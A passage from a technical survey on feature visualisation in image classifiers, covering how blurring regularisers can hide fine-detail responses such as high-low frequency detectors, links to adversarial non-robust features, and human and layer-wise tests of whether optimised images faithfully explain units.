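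They studied ordinary channels and sparse autoencoder features from the same layer of the same network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of them active at once. After tuning the settings by eye on 30 units of each kind, they used a gradient blur that weakened over the run and a mild total variation penalty for the channels. They switched both off for the autoencoder features, which were "hypersensitive to smoothing".

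## Units that respond to fine detail: high-low frequency detectors

Some units in ordinary classifiers depend on fine detail too. The best-documented family is in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes fifteen units in an early layer, mixed3a, that respond when fine texture on one side meets a smooth area on the other. The researchers had not expected such units and found them while cataloguing the early layers. A visualisation method that removed fine detail could easily have hidden them.

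### How the Distill authors identified the detectors

Schubert and colleagues began with optimised images for the fifteen units, all of which showed the same contrast between a textured side and a smooth one. To look for other patterns, they optimised several images for one unit at once, rewarding differences between them, but every image still showed the contrast.

They argue that every pixel that differs from the starting noise is there because it made the unit respond more strongly. That is true of plain ascent, but too strong for the method in *Feature Visualization*, to which they refer readers. That method works in Fourier coordinates, where one step changes the whole image, so a pixel can change without raising the activation itself. The argument also doesn't cover anything that a regulariser kept out of the image. A better defence is that a regulariser acts on both sides of the image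 alike, so it could make the whole picture smooth but could not put texture on one side only.

Photographs provided a check on the feature visualisations. The ImageNet crops that most activated unit 136, one of the detectors, include a microphone's latticework, the feathers on a hummingbird's head and the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick, all in focus against a blurred background. The unit also responded to brushed metal beside a shiny screen and to the text of a watermark, so a change of texture can activate it even where no object ends.

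Schubert and colleagues then drew test images, each split between a fine pattern and a coarse one. They rotated the pattern, varied the ratio between the two frequencies and recorded each unit's activation. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen units covered the full circle. These results are stronger evidence than the optimised images, because they involve no gradient ascent and so no regulariser.

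Schubert and colleagues studied how the units work by factorising the weights from the layer below, which means summarising many connections as combinations of a few weight patterns. They found two groups of units in that layer, one responding to fine image patterns in general and the other to coarse ones, and confirmed this with single-frequency images. Every detector combines the same two groups. On the side where a detector responds to fine texture, its weights are positive for the fine group and negative for the coarse group, and on the other side the signs are reversed.

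The fine group also responds slightly to bright green and magenta. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this may be why the textured side of the optimised images contains only those colours. Someone who saw only the images could easily mistake this slight preference for a strong one.

The next layer uses the detectors mainly to find boundaries. Of the 20 units in that layer most strongly connected to them, eight help to detect boundaries, and many later units respond in much the same way whichever side has the texture. Schubert and colleagues found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all about 30% of the way through the network. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, describe mouse cells that they think closely parallel these detectors.

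Gorton (2024) writes in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* that studying single units is "no longer favoured", because networks seem to spread many features over combinations of units. But she still used the 2017 method to draw the features she extracted from InceptionV1, so the method's treatment of fine detail still matters.

### A toy unit that prefers fine detail

An artificial unit that responds to only two patterns can illustrate the effect of a blur. Its activation rises by 1 for each unit of strength in a coarse pattern that repeats every 20 pixels (f = 0.05) and by 3 for each unit of strength in a fine pattern that repeats every 4 pixels (f = 0.25). Plain gradient ascent therefore makes the fine pattern three times as strong as the coarse one.

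Now blur the image with a width of 1 after every step. The blur keeps a share b of each pattern, which is 0.952 for the coarse one and 0.291 for the fine one. By the formula derived for Yosinski and colleagues' method, each pattern settles at b/(1 − b) times what one step adds:

- coarse: 0.952/0.048 × 1 ≈ 19.8
- fine: 0.291/0.709 × 3 ≈ 1.23

The resting image shows the coarse pattern about 16 times more strongly than the fine one, although the unit is three times as sensitive to the fine pattern. A viewer would conclude from the image that the unit detects broad stripes.

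Narrowing the blur has limited benefit. When the blur is very narrow, the implicit penalty grows with the square of the frequency, so the fine pattern has 25 times the penalty but only three times the weight. If the ascent runs until it settles, the coarse pattern is still more than eight times as strong as the fine one.

Other methods distort the balance less:

| Image | Strength of the coarse pattern relative to the fine one |
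|---|---|
| Plain ascent | 0.33 |
| Blurring the gradient, width 1 | 1.1 |
| Fourier coordinates with Adam | about 5 |
| MACO | about 5 |
| Blurring the image, width 1 | 16 |
| Typical photograph | about 5 |

The last row makes the comparison fairer to the regularisers by accounting for the amplitude of photographs, which falls roughly as 1/f. In photographs, the coarse pattern is therefore typically five times as strong as the fine one and supplies five-eighths of this unit's activation. An image that shows both patterns in that proportion reasonably represents the unit's usual input. Even by that standard, the blurred image understates the fine pattern by a factor of about three.

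In the Fourier row, Adam's rescaling of each step cancels the unit's preference between the two patterns, so in this simple case the proportions in the image come entirely from the method. A unit with the opposite preference, 3 for coarse and 1 for fine, would also give a ratio of about 5.

In a visualisation of a real high-low frequency detector, a strong blur would remove the texture from one side and leave two smooth areas with a soft border between them. A viewer might well mistake the unit for an ordinary edge detector.

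### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Anyone can see the fine texture of a microphone grille, but the static in an unregularised visualisation doesn't look like anything recognisable. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the main reason to think that removing this static may still discard information.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to each image. If the average is 0.2 but invisible changes to the images can lower it by 0.5, the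 feature is useful but *non-robust*. Ordinary training still rewards a network for using such a feature.

To test whether networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues took each training photograph, chose a new class for it and changed the pixels very slightly until a trained network assigned it to that class. They then gave the photograph the new label, so a picture that a person would still see as a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a fresh network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

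They chose the new classes either at random or by a fixed rule that moved every image of a given class to the same wrong class, for example all dogs to "cat". Under the fixed rule, the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine.

| Training labels | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
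|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 scores 10%. The last row is the most striking, because a network that had learned from visible shapes would call real dogs "cat" and score close to zero. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because 118 of its 203 ImageNet classes are dogs, so always answering "dog" could score about 58% if the test set keeps those proportions.

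Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge two complications. Gabriel Goh found that the altered photographs with random labels leak a little information about robust features, enough to explain a small part of the accuracy. This does not affect the last row, where robust features are misleading. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that a network could not learn anything useful from, so some adversarial changes do not involve predictive features.

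Another of their experiments is closer to feature visualisation. They started from an unrelated photograph and used gradient descent, without a regulariser, to match its activations in a late layer to those of a target photograph. With an ordinary network, the results looked more like the starting photograph than the target. But networks trained on these images with the targets' labels, including networks with a different architecture, classified ordinary photographs well. The changes gradient descent made were nearly invisible, but they carried information about the class.

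Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations that favour natural-looking images "actually hide features" that networks use, and they cite *Feature Visualization* as an example. Their experiments support this only in part, because they show that small, invisible changes can carry useful information but not that the static in a visualisation does. A slight change to a photograph also differs from one that builds up over thousands of steps. Repeating the relabelling experiment with the fine detail filtered out of each change would show how much of the information a blur removes.

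### Networks trained to ignore small changes

If the static came only from strides and pooling, it should appear in every network that has them. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tested networks trained adversarially. Each training step first finds the small change to each photograph that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the changed photographs, so that it learns to give the right answer despite small changes.

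One study trained two versions of ResNet-50, one in the ordinary way and one adversarially. It then ran gradient ascent on single units in the layer before the class outputs, starting from noise or random photographs and using no blur, jitter or other regulariser. The ordinary network's images looked meaningless and often resembled the starting picture. The adversarially trained network gave recognisable images, which for each unit showed the same concept from every starting point. The test photographs that most activated the unit also contained that concept.

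They compared these with images from an ordinary VGG16, regularised with random shifts and rotations. The regularised images were better than those from plain ascent but still much harder to recognise than those from the adversarially trained network. This comparison was made by eye between different architectures, so the one between the two ResNet-50s is more useful.

That comparison limits the checkerboard explanation, because both networks have the same strides and pooling but only one gave meaningless images. The architecture can produce the static without any training, as Muzellec and colleagues' untrained ResNet50 showed, but training can also remove it. In Herdt and colleagues' 2 by 2 filter, for example, changing the one weight of −1 to 1 would make the gradient uniform without changing the stride.

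The clean images don't show that the ordinary network's static was meaningless, however. Adversarial training suppresses both useless sensitivity and useful non-robust features. It also usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary photographs, as we would expect if the network had lost something useful. Engstrom and colleagues apply the preference for natural-looking patterns when training the network instead of when optimising the image. The resulting images represent that network more faithfully, but other networks may respond to different things, and the images don't help a researcher understand an existing ordinary network.

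### Later explanations

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer an explanation of adversarial examples that lies between treating them as useful signal and treating them as meaningless error. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has units by letting their directions overlap slightly. Suppose a feature's direction overlaps by 0.05 with those of 200 others. Activating each of the others by 0.1 adds 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1 to the feature, although each contributes only 0.005. Ordinary photographs activate few features at once, so this interference stays small, but an optimiser can activate all 200 together.

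If this is right, the static in a visualisation could consist of real patterns that belong to other features. It would look like noise because the patterns share only their overlap with the target. The idea would also explain why a network can learn from mislabelled images, since the changes to those images contain pieces of useful features.

Gorton and Lewis support the account with small artificial networks that store up to 100 features in 20 hidden units. More superposition mostly made these networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. The evidence from real networks is less direct, because Gorton and Lewis could not change the amount of superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness. They found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained ResNet18s more accurately than those of ordinary ones, which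 they take as a sign of less superposition.

Other replies suggest that the static may be a mixture. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are small patterns entangled with robust ones, and so may be more interpretable than they look, while others are artefacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates changes that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights. Removing only the bugs would be harmless, but a blur filters by spatial frequency, so it cannot separate them from non-robust features.

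The amount of fine detail in a network's weights also depends on ordinary training settings such as weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training. *Frequency Regularization* (Lu, 2025) measured the high-frequency energy in the first-layer weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. This energy grew to about 5.5 times its initial value without regularisation and about 2.4 times with weight decay. Weight decay also raised accuracy from 92.0% to 94.5%.

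Lu interprets this as a low-pass filter, but weight decay shrinks all weights, and the measure leaves out the low frequencies. ResNet-18 also rescales the output of each convolution, so smaller first-layer weights need not change what the network computes. The networks' behaviour is better evidence. The one with weight decay did over 6 percentage points better on low-resolution images, which suggests that it relied less on fine detail. It did worse on images with added random noise.

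Lu studied only the first layer of one small network, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. Weight decay alone doesn't seem to clean up a visualisation, since Engstrom and colleagues used it for both of their ResNet-50s and the ordinary one still gave meaningless images. But Lu's result suggests that the same blur could remove a negligible part of one network's response and a substantial part of another's.

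### Artefact of the search or part of the response

On one reading, the filter removes checkerboard artefacts that strides and pooling add to the gradient during optimisation. Photographs rarely contain such strong checkerboards, so a picture without them is closer to the unit's usual input.

The filter may instead remove part of what the unit responds to. High-low frequency detectors are the clearest case, because tests without any optimisation show that they need fine texture. The relabelling experiments show that networks can learn from the invisible patterns and often do, but this evidence is about whole networks, not single units.

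The same image may contain both a two-pixel checkerboard caused by a stride and a four-pixel texture that the unit needs, and a Gaussian blur of width 1 weakens both heavily. This favours methods that target the checkerboard, such as jitter, over methods that suppress all fine detail. A strong blur is hardest to justify in early layers, where units respond to texture directly.

A researcher can check how much a blur weakens a particular unit's response by applying the same blur to photographs that activate the unit strongly. If the activation hardly changes, the unit doesn't need the detail that the blur removes. The toy unit's activation on a typical photograph would fall by about 30%, from 8 to 5.6. We expect a much larger fall for a high-low frequency detector, because blurring the textured side removes the positive input and also activates the coarse group there, which has negative weights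 on that side.

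## Tests of what people can predict from the images

Blurring a photograph can show how much a unit depends on fine detail, but not whether someone who looks at an optimised image will understand the unit. To find that out, researchers have to show people the images and test them. Most have used the prediction test, in which people choose between two new photographs.

### Optimised images against photographs

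Borowski and colleagues ran the test in a darkened laboratory, with ten participants in one experiment and 23 in another. They used InceptionV1 and treated each channel, averaged over its positions, as a unit.

In the main version, one side of the screen showed nine reference images that strongly activated the unit, the other side showed nine that activated it least, and two photographs appeared in the middle. The participant clicked on the photograph that seemed to go with the strongly activating images, rated their confidence from 1 to 3 and then learned the right answer. The reference images were optimised in some trials and natural exemplars in others. The first experiment also included trials with no reference images.

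The optimised images came from the standard software for the 2017 method at its published settings, which use Fourier coordinates and random shifts, scalings and rotations, but no blurring. An extra term in the objective rewarded differences between the nine images, so that they would show different patterns that the unit responds to.

In the first experiment, participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images, 92% with photographs and close to 50% without reference images. On the trials they got right, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with optimised images. If participants either know the answer or guess with a 50% chance of being right, an accuracy of p means that they knew it in a share 2p − 1 of the trials, which is 64% for optimised images and 84% for photographs. On this simple model, participants guessed less than half as often with photographs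 (16% of trials, compared with 36%).

The same group later repeated the comparison online with 260 people. The gap was wider in both later experiments.

| Experiment | Units | Optimised images | Natural exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 10 participants | 45 | 82% | 92% |
| Laboratory, 23 participants | 80 | 72% | 91% |
| Online, 260 participants | 9 | 65% | 84% |

Accuracy with optimised images varies a lot between experiments, so 82% is a poor measure of how much such images convey. Photographs led to higher accuracy much more consistently. They did so for people who knew convolutional networks well and for those who didn't, and also when participants saw only one reference image, although accuracy then fell to 73% with a photograph and about 65% with an optimised image.

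Borowski and colleagues also checked whether the easily readable units shown in publications make units in general seem easier to interpret than they are. Accuracy was slightly higher for hand-picked units than for random ones, but the difference was not significant. With only nine hand-picked units, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Photographs may have an unfair advantage as explanations when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of explaining a unit is to understand how it behaves on natural inputs. That seems right for the definition of *faithful* used here, which concerns ordinary inputs, but the reply would be weaker if the aim were to predict how the unit responds to unusual images, such as adversarial examples.

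The test was also deliberately easy, because it was meant to measure the best that people could do. With nine reference images on each side, one photograph was among the 110 or so, out of 50,000, that activated the unit most, and the other was among the 20 that activated it least. Borowski and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to less extreme photographs.

### Covering part of a photograph

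Defenders of optimised images can argue that this test doesn't measure the images' main advantage, which is to separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. If the images do have this advantage, people who have seen them should be better at predicting how the response changes when part of a photograph is removed.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people could use feature visualisations to predict how covering part of a photograph changes a unit's activation. They took a photograph that activated a unit strongly and made two copies, each with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels covering a different place. In one copy the square lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants were asked to choose the copy that activated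 the unit more. For a unit that responds to dogs' heads, the right answer would be the copy with the square on the grass beside the dog.

They tested 18 units of InceptionV1, with 50 online participants for each of five kinds of reference:

| References | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine optimised images | 67% |
| Nine photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred outside one patch | 66% to 67% |

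The optimised images again came from the 2017 method. For the last row, Zimmermann and colleagues blurred everything in a photograph except the patch that mattered most to the unit, to point participants towards it. This is unrelated to blurring during the ascent.

Only the group without references differed significantly from the others, so optimised images helped, but only a little and no more than photographs did. A rule that ignores the unit and always picks the copy with the main object in view scored 63%, as did one that always picks the copy whose lower-contrast area is covered. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, which suggests that carelessness was not the problem.

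The task may have been too coarse to reveal any advantage of the optimised images. Each square covered about 16% of the image, so it could easily hide an eye together with the rest of the face, and the two squares in a pair could overlap. Accuracy tended to rise when the two copies differed more in activation. A test with smaller or better-fitted patches might favour the optimised images, but it has not been run.

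Fel and colleagues used the same task to compare MACO with the 2017 method, on class outputs of VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT. Only the MACO images helped significantly, and the ViT was the hardest network to predict.

### Larger and newer networks

These results may be modest because InceptionV1 dates from 2014. Larger networks have more units to spread concepts over, so their units might respond to cleaner concepts.

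Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found no sign that larger networks or training sets made units easier to interpret. They ran the original prediction test online with more than 1,900 people, using 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million photographs and others on 400 million. With natural exemplars, accuracy was around 80% for every network, and the newest ones did slightly worse than InceptionV1. Optimised images helped people less than photographs did for every network where both were tested.

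Zimmermann and colleagues left out the two ViTs because the 2017 method did not produce coherent images for them. An existing adaptation for ViTs did, but only by adding large-scale noise during gradient ascent, which they thought amounted to a random search for images that happen to activate the unit.

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was a partial exception. Its optimised images were significantly more helpful than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, which is consistent with Engstrom and colleagues getting clean images from such networks without any regulariser. Photographs were still far more helpful.

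The most damaging result came from making the task slightly harder. Instead of the most extreme photographs, the researchers used ones from around the 99th percentile of activation, which still activate the unit more than almost all others. On the two networks they tested, accuracy with optimised images fell close to 50%, and accuracy with reference photographs also fell sharply. Both kinds of reference seem to show a unit's extreme responses and much less about the rest of its range, which covers nearly all the inputs it will receive.

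### How much accuracy comes from elimination

Even the scores on the easy task may overstate what people understood. A participant who sees nine pictures of corn among the images that activate a unit least can reject a photograph of corn without knowing what the unit responds to.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured this effect on two of the nine networks. They kept the weakly activating reference images but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the unit. Participants scored 60.0% for the ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the ViT, instead of the expected 50%.

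The size of the shortcut depends on the network, and this can change which network looks easier to interpret. The ResNet-50 originally scored 83% and the ViT 80%, but the ViT scored about 26 points above its new baseline, compared with about 23 for the ResNet-50.

Photographs probably keep their advantage after this correction. In their second experiment, Borowski and colleagues included trials that showed only strongly activating images, so participants couldn't answer by elimination, and photographs still did better. Accuracy with optimised images also stayed above 50% in those trials, so these images must convey something about what the unit responds to.

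People are poor at the opposite inference, from strongly activating images to weakly activating ones. In *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024), 48 participants saw photographs that strongly activated a unit. They could pick out another strongly activating photograph in every layer tested, but could not easily tell which photograph activated the unit least. Strongly activating photographs therefore also describe a unit incompletely, and displays that include weakly activating images as well convey more.

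Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice test with tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating a wrong option. Participants either clicked on the place in a new photograph where they thought a feature was active, or described the feature in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six ViTs. Every participant saw a MACO image together with nine photographs and heatmaps of where the feature was active in them, so the results cannot show how much the MACO image added.

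### Stand-ins for participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing the roughly 7,000 units of InceptionV1 would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They therefore published their data, including 76,000 responses that passed their quality checks, so that others could develop automatic measures and compare them with human answers.

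Colin and colleagues describe one such measure from the same group, which replaces the participant with a calculation of image similarity. The program chooses a new photograph if it looks more like the strongly activating references than the weakly activating ones. The measure correlates with human results. Networks scored with it differ mainly in how many very hard units they have, rather than in how easy their typical unit is.

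*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes measures that convert a unit's example images into a representation of their meaning, then score how clear their common theme is or whether they contain several unrelated themes. User studies compared these scores with human judgements.

An automatic measure could compare hundreds of filter settings on thousands of units, far more than a laboratory could test with participants. But agreement with people on photographs would not guarantee agreement on optimised images, whose colours and textures are very different. In the experiments in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021), automatic measures of explanation quality did not reflect what helped people. Anyone using an automatic measure to choose a blur width should first check it against participants who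 have seen blurred images.

Some evaluations measure clarity instead of prediction. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares its own method, EnergyDPS, with MACO and DiffExplainer. Four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, looked at sets of four images for each of 100 features without knowing which method had made them. They described what the images had in common and rated how clear that common element was from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS scored highest with all six raters.

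That is good evidence that its images are clear. But the raters did not have to predict activations for photographs, where their answers could have been checked against known values. If a method produced four sharp pictures of teapots for a feature that responds to handles, the raters would agree on "teapot" and give it a high score.

### Which filters the experiments covered

None of these experiments showed people images made by blurring the image during the ascent, by alternating blurring and deblurring, or with a gradient mask. Almost all the evidence comes from images made with the 2017 recipe or MACO.

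| Study | Synthetic images that participants saw |
|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues | Fourier coordinates with random transformations |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021 | The same |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023 | The same, with the number of steps and the diversity term set for each unit |
| Fel and colleagues | The same, compared with MACO with and without its transparency map |
| Colin and colleagues | MACO, always beside photographs |

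Fel and colleagues came closest to testing a gradient mask with their transparency map, which made no significant difference to accuracy. But the map only fades parts of a finished image, whereas a gradient mask changes the image that gradient ascent produces, so this result does not show whether a mask helps or misleads people.

They also tried optimising the pixels directly, with the same ten random transformations as the Fourier version. They scored these images only automatically, and the scores were mostly a little worse than the Fourier ones. On FlexiViT, for example, the distance from photographs of the class was 1866, against 1815 for the Fourier version, while the FID was slightly better, at 247 against 250. This comparison tests the choice of coordinates and involved no participants, so it is little help in judging a blur.

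Blurred images could therefore do better or worse than the images that were tested, so the 82% and 92% don't show that they are ten points worse than photographs. For a unit that responds to a large shape, a blur might help by removing static that distracts the viewer. For a high-low frequency detector, it could remove the texture that participants need to see. An average over many units could hide both effects, so an experiment would need to report early and late layers separately.

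Such an experiment would not cost much. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues needed 63 participants, each paid $2.79, to collect 30 answers on each of 84 units. That is about $176 for each method, not counting people who fail the attention checks. They chose these sample sizes to detect differences of about ten percentage points between networks. Detecting a smaller difference between two blur widths would take more units.

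### Causes and correlates

Optimised images can still be reasonably defended. They help people do better than chance, and the experiments have not refuted the argument that they can separate causes from correlates. Zimmermann and colleagues, who are critical of the method, explain this argument in their 2023 paper. The photographs that most activate a feather detector would probably all show birds, so a viewer could not tell whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks, claws or the sky behind the birds.

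People can score well on the prediction test while being wrong about what a unit detects. Suppose a unit detects feathers, but someone believes it detects beaks. If feathers and beaks nearly always appear together in the test photographs, that person will choose correctly almost every time. The belief would lead to a wrong prediction for a feather boa, but the test contains few feather boas. An optimised image that showed only feathers might therefore be a better explanation without improving people's scores.

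The occlusion task was meant to separate features that appear together, such as a beak and a wing, because a square can cover one and leave the other. Optimised images had no advantage there either, so the defence of them now depends on distinctions too fine for a 90-pixel square to test. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) suggests one way to make the test finer. Its participants chose between two images. Both resembled the same target image, but only one activated the unit, so noticing a general resemblance to birds would not be enough to choose correctly.

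In at least one case, optimised images pointed to a real response that the top photographs did not reveal, the response of Yosinski and colleagues' dog-face channel to flowers. A researcher could look for more such cases by listing what appears in a unit's optimised images but not in its top photographs, and then testing the unit on photographs that contain only those things. Optimised images could be useful as a source of hypotheses even if they don't outperform photographs on average, as long as they are right often enough to make checking worthwhile.

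### Tuning until the picture looks right

Another criticism applies to every filter in use, including those never tested on people. Researchers adjust these methods until the pictures make sense to them, so their making sense is weaker evidence than it seems.

An essay by Explainable Intelligent Systems describes two loops in feature visualisation. In one, the computer adjusts the pixels to raise the activation. In the other, researchers adjust the objective, regularisers and settings, and keep the changes that make the images more intelligible. The essay compares the second loop to a psychologist trying one analysis after another until a result becomes statistically significant. Exploring data this way is legitimate, but it cannot also test a hypothesis. By the same reasoning, readable images from a tuned method don't confirm that a network's units have readable meanings.

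Yosinski and colleagues' choice of four settings out of 300 shows how this could happen. If only 2% of settings made meaningless patterns look like familiar shapes, a search of 300 would turn up six on average. Their four settings may not have been of this kind, but good-looking images were not enough to rule it out.

Offert (2017) argues in *"I know it when I see it"* that unregularised images are unreadable, so a regulariser has to express what the network does in terms of natural images before anyone can interpret it. He calls this a pre-interpretation. On this view, viewers never interpret the network alone, because someone has already decided what a sensible answer looks like. Offert recommends against using single images to represent what goes on inside a network, and suggests using many instead.

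A strong sense of understanding is not a good guide either. Colin and colleagues tested six networks. Participants described DINOv2's features with the most confidence, but scored lowest on DINOv2 when they had to point to where a feature was active. A researcher choosing between blur widths by eye could also feel sure about features they have misunderstood.

However, the experiments help to show the limits of this criticism. Researchers normally apply the same settings to every unit, so whatever the settings add should appear in all the images. These additions could make every image look more like a photograph, but they could not help a participant choose which of two photographs goes with a particular unit. The information that raised accuracy above chance must have come from the network. A researcher's taste is more likely to do harm by removing information, as when they blur away texture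 that looks like noise to them.

The safeguard becomes weaker when the settings change from unit to unit. Zimmermann and colleagues found in 2023 that settings tuned for InceptionV1 did not work well on other networks, and that the values the paper's first authors judged best could differ even between two units in the same layer. They wrote rules to avoid choosing by eye for each unit. The ascent ran for at least 2,500 steps and stopped according to the size of the gradient. The diversity term was as strong as it could be while the images still activated the unit at least as much as any photograph.

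Anyone who wants to keep a blur could likewise choose its width on one set of units, then measure people's accuracy on units left out of that choice.

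## Tests of whether the network treats the images like photographs

People can do badly on a prediction test for reasons unrelated to the network, such as tiredness or being unable to tell terrier breeds apart. The processing test avoids this problem by comparing the activations that optimised images and photographs produce in each layer. Geirhos and colleagues ran it on InceptionV1, the network that Borowski and colleagues had used in their experiments with people.

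### The score for one layer

A layer's output for an image is a list of numbers, 802,816 of them in InceptionV1's largest layer. For each pair of images, Geirhos and colleagues ranked the entries in both lists and computed the correlation between the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. The table works through an example for an invented layer with five entries.

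| Entry | Cat photo A | Cat photo B | Aeroplane photo | "Cat" visualisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 40 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 55 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 30 |
| Rank correlation with cat photo A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The aeroplane's 0.2 counts as 0 and the second cat photograph's 0.8 counts as 1, so the visualisation's 0.3 becomes (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2), or about 0.17. Its activations are much larger than those of the photographs, but this does not lower its score, because only their ranking counts.

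The calculation covered 138 layers and sub-layers. Comparing every ImageNet validation photograph with every photograph of another class would have taken about 1,800 years at three correlations a second, so Geirhos and colleagues drew ten classes at random, made ten visualisations of each and computed only a sample of the correlations. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

The visualisations came from Lucent, a version of the 2017 software, at its standard settings. Lucent ran 512 steps in Fourier coordinates with random shifts, scalings and rotations, but no blur, total variation penalty or gradient mask.

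### Where the match appears

The similarity score stayed close to 0, the level for photographs from a different class, over the first two thirds of the network, or roughly 90 layers. It rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues published smoothed curves rather than a table of values.

The late rise is weak evidence that the network treats the visualisations like photographs. The ascent optimises the final output, so the layers just before it have to move towards a cat-like pattern whatever happens in earlier layers. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that similar activations in a late layer can come from different activations in earlier ones.

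They accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in its simplest features, such as edges and colours. But they argue that to explain how the network recognises cats, it should match photographs in the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects.

The score for a single layer can be unreliable when same-class and different-class photographs have similar correlations. Suppose same-class photographs correlate at 0.50 and different-class ones at 0.48. A visualisation then scores 0.5 if it correlates at 0.49 with photographs of its class, and −0.5 if it correlates at 0.47. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where the two reference correlations differed by less than 0.01, and averaged the score over seven neighbouring layers. A low score across some 90 layers is much harder to explain as noise.

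Another possible explanation is that networks process any unusual picture differently. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the photograph comparisons on two other datasets. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs of the ImageNet classes, which standard classifiers recognise noticeably less well, and NINCO contains only objects from outside those classes. In both, activations for two photographs of the same class were still much more similar than those for a visualisation and an ImageNet photograph of its class, except in the last few layers.

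That control doesn't closely match the original check, because it compares unusual photographs with others from the same dataset, while the check compares visualisations with ordinary photographs. Comparing pencil drawings of cats with photographs of cats would be a closer parallel, and would show how much of the mismatch comes from the style of the picture.

### Constraints that bring the images closer to photographs

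Stronger constraints seem to improve the match. Fel and colleagues measured something similar for MACO with their "distance from photographs of the class", which compares activations in the network's intermediate layers. MACO reduced this distance on all three networks, but the paper does not give the distance between two ordinary photographs of the same class, so it is unclear how much of the gap remains.

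*Feature Accentuation* goes further by starting the ascent from a photograph x₀ and maximising

a(τ(x)) − λ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖.

Here a is the unit's activation, as before, and h is the list of activations in an early layer. The operation τ applies the same random crop and noise to both images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The image can change freely as long as its activations in the early layer stay close to those of the photograph. When the researchers applied the penalty to the pixels instead, the photograph hardly changed. When they applied it in a very deep layer, objects appeared that were not in the photograph.

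They then ran the layer-by-layer check, using ordinary correlation averaged over all layers. Conventional visualisations again matched photographs poorly. The altered photographs, which they call accentuations, matched photographs of the class better, on average, than those photographs matched each other.

A score above 1 may simply mean that an image is unusually typical of its class. Suppose that each photograph's activations combine a pattern shared by the whole class with the photograph's own peculiarities, and that the shared pattern accounts for 25% of the variance. Two photographs then correlate at 0.25, but an image with only the shared pattern correlates with each of them at √0.25, or 0.5.

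The method also starts with an advantage, because an unaltered photograph of the class would already score about 1. With no penalty, the image drifted towards an ordinary visualisation and the match got worse. A very strong penalty gave excellent scores in early layers but poorer ones in later layers, so a moderate value of λ worked best.

A natural-looking result can still mislead. The researchers took a photograph of an iguana and accentuated the classes whose outputs the photograph lowered most. Features of a school bus appeared, although the network had detected none in the original. The researchers recommend an opacity mask that shows the changes only where the original photograph contributed to the unit's activation.

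A high score on this check is also weaker evidence when the method optimises for something close to what the check measures. This applies to the accentuations and to the images produced by Görgün and colleagues, whose method matches activations in several layers to those from photographs.

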